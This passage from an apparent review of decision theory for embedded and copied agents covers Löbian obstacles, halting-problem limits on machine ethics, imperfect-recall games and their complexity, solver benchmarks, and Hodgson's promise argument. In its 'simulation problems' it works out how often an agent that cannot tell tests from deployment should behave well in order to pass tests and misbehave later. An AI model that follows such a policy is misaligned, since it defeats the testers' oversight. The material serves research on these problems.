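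The order of the search matters more. If an agent tries short proofs first and acts on the first one that establishes a payoff for both bills, it will take the 10, because the direct proof that the 10 pays 10 is very short. But the direct proof gets longer as the world gets harder to predict, while the spurious one stays about the same length. To compare two vaccination plans directly, an agent would have to prove how an epidemic spreads through a population, so it might well find a spurious proof first.

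People don't seem to have this trouble. In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski suggests that people may hold equally absurd beliefs about options they reject. Someone who knows she will take the 10 might imagine that she would have to be blind to take the 5. Her belief does no harm because she takes the 10 anyway, but a formal agent can get stuck with an absurd belief about the better option.

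An agent that uses probabilities has a related difficulty. The usual way to calculate P(s | a) in the welfare formula is to divide the probability that the action and the outcome both happen by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will not take the action, it has to divide by zero.

A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may still not be sensible. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because a damaged agent would do many other harmful things. If this is the agent's only reason for going left, it may be missing a better path.

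The agent can correct such beliefs by taking every action now and then. This works when the agent faces many similar decisions and can recover from the bad ones. Garrabrant points out that an agent that keeps experimenting will sooner or later do something irreversible, such as shutting itself down. An action may also have different results when taken as an experiment than when chosen on its merits, for instance if other people can tell which it is.

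Another remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take some action takes a different one. A sound proof system then cannot prove in advance what the agent will do, which blocks the spurious proof. Garrabrant describes how the rule can fail if the search for proofs has gaps. The search might miss a proof of "I take the 5" but find one of "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which does not trigger the rule but works just as well in the spurious proof.

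He also shows that an agent can go wrong even if it ignores proofs about itself. Suppose it has a twin with the same program, and both get nothing if they choose differently. If the program defaults to the 5 whenever its proofs conflict, the agent can prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the 5, so taking the 10 would earn nothing.

### Trusting later versions of itself

Most of the good that a long-lived agent does depends on its later decisions. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent that departs from a safe default action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. The alternative may be to rewrite its own program, or just to keep running and decide again tomorrow. In either case, the agent must prove that its later version will choose well.

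An agent that acts only on proofs may consider changing its program to a later version that also acts only on proofs. To justify the change, it might try to show that whatever the later version proves will be true, so its choices will be good. If both versions use the same proof system, the agent needs that system to prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for every relevant statement S. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove every such S, including false ones. A consistent system therefore cannot prove all these implications. The agent may be unable to justify even an obviously harmless change to its program, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

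If the designer adds the missing trust as an assumption, the agent may put off acting forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox and illustrate it with an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button today, then tomorrow it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. It trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

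A welfare function that counts people equally whenever they live can create such a goal, for example if a permanent vaccine reserve would do the same total good whichever year the agent builds it. The paradox also requires an endless future. If there is a last day, the agent must act on that day, and its earlier versions can safely rely on it doing so.

The simplest repair is a series of ever stronger proof systems, each able to justify trust in the one below. An agent that starts with the seventh system can approve a successor that uses the sixth, but after seven rewrites it has none left. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite series in which each system can justify trust in the next. This allows unlimited rewrites, but the trust covers only some kinds of statements, and when they apply it to welfare, the agent must discount the future.

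The difficulty also affects agents that do not work with mathematical proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system using probabilities instead runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential statements, and proposes weaker logics that avoid this. But an agent does not need a guarantee that every statement it will ever prove is true if it accepts good evidence that its successor is reliable, as people do with their future selves.

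### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) draws conclusions about machine ethics directly from the halting problem. In its example, an engineer of doubtful loyalty has written the software for a railway switch. A robot must detain her if the software would ever direct a train onto a track where people are working, and must eventually release her if it would not. The robot can read the whole program, so it has all the information it needs, but no algorithm gives the right answer for every program she might have written.

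Englert and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if the engineer guarantees that her software responds quickly to every input. For any program B, the switch software could read an input of n symbols, simulate B for n steps, and misdirect the train exactly when B halts within those steps. This software always responds quickly, but some input causes an accident if and only if B eventually halts. A robot that could always tell whether such an input exists could therefore solve the halting problem.

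This argument works only if inputs can be arbitrarily long. If the switch accepts only 40-bit inputs and has no memory of earlier ones, the robot can test all 1.1 trillion of them. Englert and colleagues accept that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. They recommend requiring producers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. A robot that releases only engineers with a valid proof of safety would never release a saboteur, but it might detain some honest engineers whose safe software lacks a proof.

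In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) concludes that machines that learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents. In one example, a military drone is about to strike an air base when civilians gather nearby. If its moral reasoning never reaches a verdict, the drone carries out the strike it had already chosen. Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could determine in advance whether the reasoning will end.

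This does not follow from Turing's theorem, which rules out a checker that works for every program. The designer needs a checker for only this drone. The designer could add a timer that calls off the strike unless the reasoning finishes within two seconds, and could then easily prove that the drone always acts in time. Passamonti stresses that learned principles are inscrutable, but an inscrutable program can still have a known running time. A single pass through a neural network of fixed size takes a fixed number of steps, whatever the network has learned.

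He could reply that a drone that calls off a strike because it ran out of time has not made a moral judgement. That may be right, but it is a claim about what moral judgement is, and the halting problem is irrelevant to it. He also assumes, without argument, that a human operator would always reach a decision.

### What a time limit solves

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent cannot in general compute how far ahead its own predictions remain accurate. The paper only sketches a proof, and the claim covers arbitrary chaotic environments. If prediction errors grow at a known rate, Ganguly's formula gives an estimate. For example, if errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends the forecast by about 6.6 days. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that an agent with a limited computing budget has no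 general procedure for certifying that it, or its successor, will do well across a range of unseen tasks.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest of these results. It considers an automatic checker that decides whether a new version of an agent should replace the old one. If the checker always reached a verdict and approved exactly those versions that are better, someone could write a new version that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if approved and well if rejected. Either verdict would be wrong, so no such checker exists. As in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the option is good exactly when the agent turns it down.

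Moser and colleagues also show that this can be avoided if a version counts as successful only when it finishes its task within T steps, and if the checker considers a finite list of candidates. The checker can then run them all and compare the results. The trick no longer works because the checker runs for more than T steps, so a candidate that runs it cannot finish in time.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same thinking to design. No algorithm can determine for every possible AI model whether it behaves as people want. But engineers can build a model from components whose behaviour they have already proved acceptable, and require it to halt after a finite number of steps.

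This answers arguments from undecidability well, but the remaining questions may still be slow to answer, and a deadline can create other problems. In one example from Moser and colleagues, an agent can solve all ten of its tasks, but none within the time limit. Each new version solves one more task in time but can no longer solve another, even with unlimited time. After five approved updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Occasional tests with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

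A deadline also doesn't prevent a prediction from making itself false. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza et al., 2026) proposes an optical experiment in which a program predicts which of two detectors will register a photon. A controller reads the prediction and adjusts the apparatus so that the photon goes to the other detector. The prediction is wrong however quickly the program makes it. A rougher prediction would also fail, because the controller can reverse any definite answer.

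Wani and colleagues' remedy is to stop the prediction from affecting the outcome it predicts. The hospital system could do this by keeping its forecasts secret until the managers have placed their orders. An agent would find this harder when forecasting its own present choice, because the forecast is of little use unless it informs that choice.

### When a rough self-model is enough

An agent may not need to predict its own behaviour exactly. *World-models containing self-models*, a forum post, suggests that an agent can learn a model of itself from experience, along with its model of everything else. In the post's example, an action earns a fairly large reward but leaves the agent unable to do anything for the rest of the episode. A planner that learns only what each action does to the world will miss this drawback, because it assumes that it can always choose freely at the next step.

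Suppose the action yields 10 units of welfare in the first of ten weeks, and normal operation yields 3 units a week. The planner expects 10 + 9 × 3 = 37 units from the action and 30 from normal operation, so it takes the action. The agent is then inactive for the other nine weeks, and the total is only 10. The proposed solution is a second model that predicts the next state of the world from the present one, without taking the agent's action as given. Since the agent's behaviour helps determine the next state, this model learns that inactivity follows the action, and the planner can allow for it.

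Such a model works well for regular behaviour, as Lloyd's wife found at lunch, but less well when the choice depends on the details of a long calculation. A reply to the post considers an agent that tests every hypothesis of up to l bits, running each for up to t steps. This takes about 2ˡ × t steps in total, but a hypothesis that describes the agent has only t steps to predict what the whole agent will do. Even with 20-bit hypotheses, it would have to predict a computation about a million times longer than its own. This may be possible when one option is clearly best, but when two regions need the drug almost equally, a small error can reverse the prediction.

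A self-model can also become wrong because the agent relies on it. Suppose an AI system allocates a hospital's ten weekly doses of a drug, and every patient needs a second dose a week after the first. The system has always started five new patients a week, which leaves enough for the second doses, so its self-model predicts that every patient who gets a first dose will get a second. One week, ten extra doses arrive. Because the system trusts this prediction, it gives five patients their second dose and starts fifteen new ones. The following week the hospital has only ten doses, so five of those fifteen patients don't get their second dose on time.

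## What changes when many copies of the agent choose at once?

A self-model helps one installation of the hospital system predict its own later choices. But the same program runs in thirty-nine other hospitals, and copies that receive the same input make the same choice. An action that helps when one hospital takes it may do harm when all forty do. The system therefore needs the policy that works best when every copy follows it. Finding that policy is intractable even for two copies that each make a single choice, and the easier goals researchers have proposed can leave everyone much worse off.

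### One choice in many places

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats a decision as the output of a computation. A program S receives an input X, which contains everything the agent remembers and observes, and returns an output. Dai pictures the physical world as a larger program that runs S in various places. The choice of output makes a difference wherever S runs on X, and wherever the world runs another program that always gives the same output as S. The agent should choose the output whose combined effects it most prefers.

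Suppose a hospital manager ran a copy of the system last night to learn today's decision. On Dai's view, the system's choice today determines the output of both runs, even though last night's run is already over.

To pursue the goal Dai describes, the agent would have to find every place where its output matters and work out the effects there. Dai assigns this work to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but leaves the subroutine's design as an open problem.

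Game theorists have a more precise model for copies that cannot share information. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat them as one player with imperfect recall, which means a player who forgets. Imagine an official who visits the forty hospitals in turn, makes a decision at each, and forgets everything before she reaches the next. At each hospital she can use only what she sees there, and if two hospitals look the same to her, she has to follow the same rule at both. Forty copies that cannot communicate are in the same position. The order of her visits makes no difference, because she carries nothing from one to the next. A single player is enough because all the copies share one welfare function and so have no conflicting interests. (Agents that are similar but not copies need a different treatment, which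 the next section gives.)

An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. A policy fixes one set of action probabilities for each information set, so all copies with the same input use the same probabilities. The model also covers tests in simulation, because an agent acting in the real world may not know what a simulated copy of it did earlier.

If a single player remembers everything, a program can find her best policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible sequence of choices and chance events. She also never needs to randomise. A player who forgets no longer has either guarantee, and may need to randomise. Suppose all forty installations receive the same request for a spare shipment, which does good only if exactly one hospital sends it. If the policy is to send, forty shipments arrive, and if it is not to send, none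 does. The best policy is for each copy to send with a probability of 1/40, which produces exactly one shipment about 37 per cent of the time. If each installation's input also included its hospital's number, the policy could be for only hospital 1 to send, and exactly one shipment would always arrive.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the best-known problem of this kind in 1997. The forum post *the absent minded driver* uses a version by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. A driver comes to intersection X, where he can exit for a payoff of 0 or continue to a second intersection, Y. At Y he can exit for a payoff of 4 or continue for 1. He cannot tell X from Y, and he does not remember whether he has already passed an intersection.

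If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Suppose he continues with probability p at any intersection. He gets 4 if he continues at X and exits at Y, and 1 if he continues at both, so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes that his two choices are linked only because his memory is imperfect. The problem involves no predictor and no second agent.

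The driver can get confused if he reconsiders his plan on the road. He always reaches X and reaches Y two-thirds of the time, so 60% of his arrivals at an intersection are at X. Suppose he considers changing only his current choice. Exiting gives 0 at X and 4 at Y, for an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing at X takes him to Y, where his plan is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, and continuing at Y gives 1. The average for continuing is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, the same as for exiting, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

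Suppose he assumes that any new probability q will apply at both intersections, but still gives X a probability of 0.6. He then maximises 0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) and chooses q = 1/3. That plan has an expected payoff of only 1, so reconsidering has made him worse off. His mistake is to count long trips twice, first by including both of their arrivals in the figure of 0.6, and again by assuming that his change of mind takes effect at both intersections. If he counts each trip once, he maximises 4q − 3q² again and keeps to 2/3.

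Tewolde and colleagues therefore pair each way of reasoning about a change with a way of assigning beliefs. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers changing one choice while all the others stay the same, and it assigns beliefs by counting arrivals. An agent that follows evidential decision theory assumes that every choice in the information set changes together, and it assigns beliefs by counting trips. Some work on teams avoids the issue. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for example, assumes that players always know how many moves have gone by, but a driver who cannot tell X from Y does not know this.

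### A bad policy that no single copy can improve

The two ways of reasoning can lead to very different levels of welfare. Suppose two installations receive the same outbreak alert, and each chooses plan A or plan B. Welfare is 1 if both pick A, 0.1 if both pick B, and 0 if they choose differently.

If both copies pick B, welfare is 0.1. If one switched to A while the other kept to B, welfare would fall to 0. Both picking B is therefore a causal equilibrium, meaning that no single instance can raise welfare by deviating once while all the others keep to the policy. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because welfare would rise to 1 if both copies switched to A.

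If each copy picks A with probability p, expected welfare is p² + 0.1(1 − p)². A third causal equilibrium is at p = 1/11, where A and B are equally good for either copy, given what the other does. Welfare there is only 1/11, or about 0.09, the lowest of any policy. A program that improves p in small steps will end at "both pick B" if it starts below 1/11 and at "both pick A" if it starts above.

Evidential reasoning solves the problem only because the copies have the same input. Suppose one input includes the word "north" and the other the word "south". There are now two information sets, and an evidential agent in the north assumes that its decision changes only what northern copies do. Switching to A would again reduce welfare to 0, so "both pick B" is now also an evidential equilibrium. The same kind of label that let one of forty hospitals send the shipment therefore prevents evidential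 reasoning from solving this problem.

The best policy as judged before any instance acts (the ex ante optimal policy) is always an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one, but neither statement holds in reverse.

### Welfare as a polynomial

Expected welfare is a polynomial in general, as it was for the driver and the two copies. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of the choices and chance events that lead to it. Expected welfare is the sum of these products, each multiplied by the welfare of its outcome. Since the chance probabilities are fixed numbers, this sum is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions on any path through the game, so forty copies that each decide once give a polynomial of degree at most forty.

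Tewolde and colleagues also prove the converse, that every polynomial is the expected welfare of some problem of this kind. One example is 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z are the probabilities of answering "yes" to the first, second and third of three questions. A fair coin selects one of the two terms. For 2x²y, the player faces the first question twice and the second once, and receives 4 if every answer is "yes". For −3xyz, she faces each question once and receives −6 if every answer is "yes". Otherwise she receives nothing. Each term comes up half the time, so the expected payoff equals the polynomial. The x² arises because she answers the first question twice without remembering the first time.

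Choosing a policy for copies is as hard as maximising polynomials whose variables are probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues use this to prove that finding the ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, even in games with a single information set and at most three steps.

Suppose two copies of the agent each name a person on Facebook. Welfare is 1 if the two people are friends, and 0 if they are not or if both copies name the same person. A theorem proved by Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus in 1965 implies that one best policy is to choose at random, with equal probability, from the largest group of mutual friends. If that group has k members, the copies succeed unless they name the same person, so expected welfare is 1 − 1/k. A program that could compute the best expected welfare quickly could therefore also find the size of the largest group quickly.

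Approximation is harder to rule out. A fully polynomial approximation scheme gets within any chosen error of the best value, in time polynomial in the problem's size and in one divided by the error. Tewolde and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists unless NP = ZPP, again even with one information set. ZPP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a randomised program can answer without error in polynomial time on average, and most theorists believe it is smaller than NP. In the friends problem, a largest group of 300 gives a best welfare only 1/89,700 higher than a largest group of 299, so a method must be very accurate to tell them apart.

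The friends problem is easier when a fixed, coarse error is allowed. A program can get within 0.01 of the best welfare by checking groups of up to 100 people, since an even choice among 100 mutual friends gives 0.99. For n people this takes about n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but impractical.

With many information sets, even a coarse approximation is intractable. Suppose chance picks a random condition from a 3-SAT problem with n switches, and three copies each see the name of one switch in that condition and decide whether to turn it on. Welfare is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each copy sees only the name of its switch, so the shared policy amounts to one setting for all n switches, and expected welfare is the share of conditions that this setting meets. Random settings meet seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because only one of the eight ways to set three switches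 fails. Johan Håstad proved that doing noticeably better is NP-hard, even when some setting meets every condition. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this theorem in *Imperfect-Recall Games* to show that computing the best welfare to within any fixed error below 1/8 is also NP-hard.

All of these problems are decidable. An exact best policy may require irrational probabilities, but a program can always determine whether some policy reaches a given level of welfare, using only a polynomial amount of memory.

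### Copies that see different things

The hospitals usually see different figures. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* (Chu and Halpern, 2018) studies the simplest case. Chance makes one move, two players each observe something about it, and each then acts once. Both receive the same payoff. Deciding whether they can reach a given expected payoff is NP-complete. Getting within a fixed fraction of the best payoff is also intractable.

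Their proof also uses 3-SAT. Chance picks a condition and one of its three switches. One player sees only the switch and turns it on or off. The other sees only the condition and names one of its switches. They receive 3 if the second player names the switch that chance picked and its setting makes the condition true, and nothing otherwise. The second player names the right switch one time in three, so their expected payoff is at most 1. They reach 1 only if one setting of all the switches meets every condition.

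The problem is hard because the players must agree on one plan for many possible circumstances. Without the chance move it would be easy, since they could look up the best outcome and each do their part. Chu and Halpern show that the problem stays NP-complete even if neither player ever has more than three possibilities to consider. Their practical example is an airline whose pilots choose their own routes.

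When the agents act repeatedly, the problem becomes much harder. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents that share a goal but receive separate observations over a limited number of steps. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. Solving it probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

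Suppose an installation sees one positive or negative test a week for ten weeks and chooses between two actions each time. There are 2,046 possible records of up to ten tests, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, or about 10⁶¹⁶. A single planner does not need to compare them all. It can estimate how likely the hidden facts are from each record and find the best action for each record separately by working backward from the last week. Planning for two installations with separate tests is harder because the records can't be handled separately. The best action after one record depends on what the other installation does after each record it might have seen.

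Bernstein and colleagues prove the result with a tiling problem. One example has a square grid with about a trillion cells and a list of rules about which kinds of tile may lie side by side. Two agents each learn the coordinates of one randomly chosen cell, bit by bit over 80 steps. Each then names a tile for its cell without knowing which cell the other has. They lose a point if they have the same cell and name different tiles, or if their cells are neighbours and the tiles break the rules. To be certain of never losing a point, they need a tiling of the whole grid that follows the rules, even though the description of the problem is short. Running the same program gives them no advantage, because any two agents that succeed must already be using the same tiling.

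Communication can make planning easier. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the extra difficulty arises because the agents have no shared estimate of the state of the world. If they can make all their observations public, the problem becomes planning by a single agent with partly hidden facts, which is PSPACE-complete. This is still intractable, but less so. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) find that adding communication does not reduce the worst-case difficulty for any class of problems they study. The two findings are compatible if sending messages can carry a penalty, since the class then includes cases where the penalty is too high for the agents to send any. Goldman and Zilberstein also identify useful special cases solvable in polynomial time, including some in which each agent affects only its own part of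 the world and all of them work towards a definite goal.

### Settling for an equilibrium

Finding the best policy is intractable in general, so researchers have asked how hard it is to find an equilibrium instead. Tewolde and colleagues show that the causal equilibria are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the welfare polynomial. These are the policies at which expected welfare has no upward slope in any direction the probabilities are allowed to move. They include the peaks, but also some flat points that are not peaks, such as p = 1/11 in the two-copy example.

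Finding a causal equilibrium to very high precision is CLS-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class CLS ("continuous local search"). A program can solve any problem in this class by moving through a continuous space in small steps, each of which improves some score. A solution always exists because the score cannot rise forever, but reaching it may take exponentially many steps. Theorists believe that CLS-complete problems have no fast general method. They are probably not NP-hard, though, because if one of them were, every "no" answer to an NP question would also have a short proof.

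The hardness result holds even for games with a single information set and no chance events. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues proved that the problem is no harder than CLS, but their proof required an easily computed lower bound on how often the player reaches each information set that she reaches at all. In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues removed this condition by judging each deviation by its effect on expected welfare from the start of the game, so that a mistake in a situation that almost never arises counts for almost nothing.

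Their 2024 results also depend heavily on the precision required. In the table, "very high" precision allows an error exponentially small in the size of the game, and "moderate" precision allows one that shrinks only polynomially.

| Goal | Very high precision | Moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some policy reaches a given welfare | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find an evidential equilibrium, with a fixed limit on the number of actions per situation | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
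| Find a causal equilibrium | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

PLS is a class of discrete local search problems. It contains CLS, and theorists believe it is larger. If the number of actions has no fixed limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can find evidential equilibria even to moderate precision, unless NP = ZPP. With one information set, an evidential equilibrium is the best policy, so the two are equally hard to find.

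Causal equilibria are also easier to recognise than evidential ones. A program can check a causal equilibrium in polynomial time because it only has to test each single action in each situation. For an evidential equilibrium it has to consider every mixture of actions, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general.

### When other people respond

The copies may also face an opponent. Suppose a manager has hidden spare stock in one of two warehouses, and two installations can expose him only if both inspect the right one. If both always inspect the north warehouse, he hides the stock in the south one. If each installation tosses its own coin to choose a warehouse, they catch him a quarter of the time wherever he hides the stock. If he chooses a warehouse at random, they do better by both inspecting the north one, which catches him half the time. But then he would hide everything in the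 south. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because whatever policies the two sides adopt, one side can gain by changing its own.

The two installations cannot coordinate their coin tosses. If both could see the same toss and the manager could not, they would catch him half the time wherever he hid the stock, and neither they nor the manager could do better.

Tewolde and colleagues give a similar example, in which a footballer forgets which way she had decided to shoot. They prove that telling games that have a Nash equilibrium from games that lack even an approximate one is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains questions about whether some choice works against every possible reply. Theorists believe that this class is larger than NP. Evidential equilibria may not exist either, and the same task is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for them too. A causal equilibrium always exists, and finding one to very high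 precision is complete for PPAD, the class that also captures the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria among players who forget nothing.

### How well solvers do in practice

These are worst-case results, and until recently researchers had studied such problems mostly in theory. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmark for them, with 61 problems in three families and game trees of between 86 and about 23 million nodes.

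In the simulation problems, a tester runs an agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well. The agent cannot tell the tests from deployment. Suppose there are always two tests, and the agent gets 10 for misbehaving after deployment, 1 for behaving, and nothing if it fails a test. If it behaves with probability g each time, its expected payoff is g³ + 10g²(1 − g), so its best policy is to behave about 74 per cent of the time. More tests would raise this figure.

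In the detection problems, which resemble the game Battleship, an agent searches a network for groups of suitable people, such as blood donors. To protect privacy, it forgets the unsuitable people it has checked. The third family consists of randomly generated games.

The commercial solver Gurobi searches for the best policy, and if it finishes, the policy it returns is guaranteed to be the best. It finished on 17 of the 61 problems. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on the others with more than about 20,000. The remaining methods look only for causal equilibria. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the policy a small step in the direction that improves the payoff fastest. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to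 the positive totals. A variant called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero after every round.

| Method | Problems on which it converged, of 61 | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| RM⁺ | 55 | 43 |

Most runs had a limit of four hours. On the largest simulation problem, with 4 million nodes, gradient descent took 45 minutes and RM⁺ took seven, and both reached the same value. On a random problem with 23 million nodes, gradient descent took about 3 hours 37 minutes, while RM⁺ took about 23 minutes and reached a slightly higher value. Tewolde and colleagues describe RM⁺ as often several orders of magnitude faster. On the larger problems that both methods finished, it was less than ten times faster, but gradient descent failed to finish many others that RM⁺ solved.

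AMSGrad, a version of gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, converged most often. However, the researchers tried it with 27 settings on every problem and reported the fastest run, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune. These results now have some theoretical support. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that a form of RM⁺ always approaches a causal equilibrium, although plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

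The equilibria that regret matching found were optimal on all 14 simulation and detection problems that Gurobi solved. Regret matching did less well on the random problems. On one with about 12,000 nodes, it stopped at a value of 0.93 in under a second, while Gurobi took over an hour to find the best value, 1.00. The best value is unknown for the largest problems, so there the methods can only be compared with each other.

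### What a local optimum can cost

In the worst case, almost all the available welfare can be lost. Tewolde and colleagues construct a family of polynomials to show this, and one of them has a simple interpretation. Suppose 200 copies each join a vaccination campaign with probability x. If all 200 join, they eradicate a disease, which is worth 100 units of welfare. If a particular hundred of them all join, this costs 2 units, whatever the others do. Welfare is otherwise 0.01, so the expected total is

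100x²⁰⁰ − 2x¹⁰⁰ + 0.01.

Full participation gives 98.01 and no participation gives 0.01. But when the level of participation, x, is below about 0.955, a small increase in x lowers the expected net benefit. Gradient descent and regret matching both reduce x to zero when they start in that range, which happens more than 95 per cent of the time with a random starting point.

Regret matching can also fail where gradient descent succeeds. Suppose welfare is 16 if two particular copies choose A and two others choose B, and zero otherwise. All four have the same input, so the best policy is to choose A or B with equal probability, which gives an expected welfare of 1. Gradient descent finds this policy if it starts close enough. Regret matching takes such a large first step that all four copies end up choosing the same action, and welfare stays at zero.

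Restarting from many random points often helps. In the campaign example, 65 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance that at least one finds full participation. But the number of attempts needed grows with the number of copies that must act together, and a program that has found only poor equilibria generally cannot determine whether a much better policy exists. A designer could also change what each copy maximises, for instance by crediting it with its own share of the result, a method discussed in a later section.

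Tewolde and colleagues ask whether causal reasoning is better suited to agents with limited computing power, since causal equilibria are easier to find. The two-copy example suggests caution, because part of what makes them easier to find is that more policies qualify. In that example, the additional policies are worth 0.1 and 0.09, while the best policy is worth 1. The best policy is also a causal equilibrium, so if the designer finds it before deployment, copies that reason causally have no reason to abandon it. For the two copies, the designer can find it just by comparing "both pick A" with "both pick B".

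## Can agents that predict one another reach the outcome best for all?

Suppose the forty hospitals bought their systems from different makers instead of running copies of one program, and every system tries to do what is best for everyone. Each system's best choice now depends on what it expects the others to choose, and the others are in the same position. Philosophers argued about whether such agents can coordinate long before computer scientists took up the question.

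### Hodgson's argument about promises

D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that perfectly rational agents who each maximise welfare, and know this about one another, would lose the benefits of promising and truth-telling. Suppose the system at one hospital, North, promises to ship the drug to another, South. If South prepares and North sends the drug, welfare rises by 10 units. If South does not prepare and North keeps the drug for its own patients, welfare rises by 6. If North sends the drug but South has not prepared, the shipment spoils and the total gain is zero. The total gain is also zero if South prepares and nothing arrives, because South has postponed other treatments for nothing, which cancels the good that the drug does at North.

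North should send the drug only if it expects South to prepare, and South should prepare only if it expects North to send. The promise makes a difference only if it makes South more confident that North will send. But South has reason to be more confident only if the promise gives North a reason to send, and it does that only if South becomes more confident. The reasoning is circular, so the promise gives neither agent a reason to change what it expects of the other.

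Peter Singer replied in 1972 that telling the truth has an advantage over lying when a question has many possible false answers. Suppose North tells South which of ten warehouses holds the spare stock, and South can search only one and is equally likely to believe or disbelieve the message. If North tells the truth, South finds the stock half the time. If North lies, South finds it only by disbelieving the message and then picking the right warehouse from the other nine, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* (2009) points out that this advantage disappears when a question has only two possible answers, because someone who disbelieves a lie will then choose the true answer.

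David Lewis made a more general reply in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). In the abstract on PhilArchive, he objects that Hodgson tacitly allows his utilitarians no premises beyond those that describe the example. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, recounts Lewis's case, in which two agents in separate rooms each press a red or a green button, and things go well only if they press the same one. One agent tells the other that it has pressed red. The example is consistent with a further premise, that both agents are truthful whenever it would be best for the listener to have true beliefs. Given that premise, the listener believes the message and presses red. Allan Gibbard gave a similar answer for two people who have agreed to play tennis. If both know that people in their society have kept such agreements before, each has a reason to turn up.

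Piper thinks that both replies beg the question, because Hodgson was asking how such habits could arise among these agents. This is a fair objection if the agents have to derive everything from their own rationality and goodwill. But Hodgson concluded that they would lose the benefits of promising, which requires showing that they cannot have the habit. Rationality and goodwill are compatible with both having it and lacking it, because acting on promises is best for both North and South if they expect each other to do so, while ignoring promises is best if they expect them to mean nothing.

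Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, found a different gap in Hodgson's discussion of punishment. Suppose a ruler punishes only when this does good, and the number of chances to commit a crime is fixed. Punishing the last crime cannot deter anyone, so the ruler will not punish it. Everybody knows this, so punishing the crime before it cannot deter anyone either, and the same reasoning works back to the first. Regan points out that every step assumes that people's expectations stay the same whatever the ruler does. If expectations were that rigid, punishment would do no good and the ruler would be right to give it up, but the argument fails if people learn from what the ruler does.

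### The best act and the best pattern

Regan's main example has the same payoffs as North's promise. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The table shows the total welfare.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

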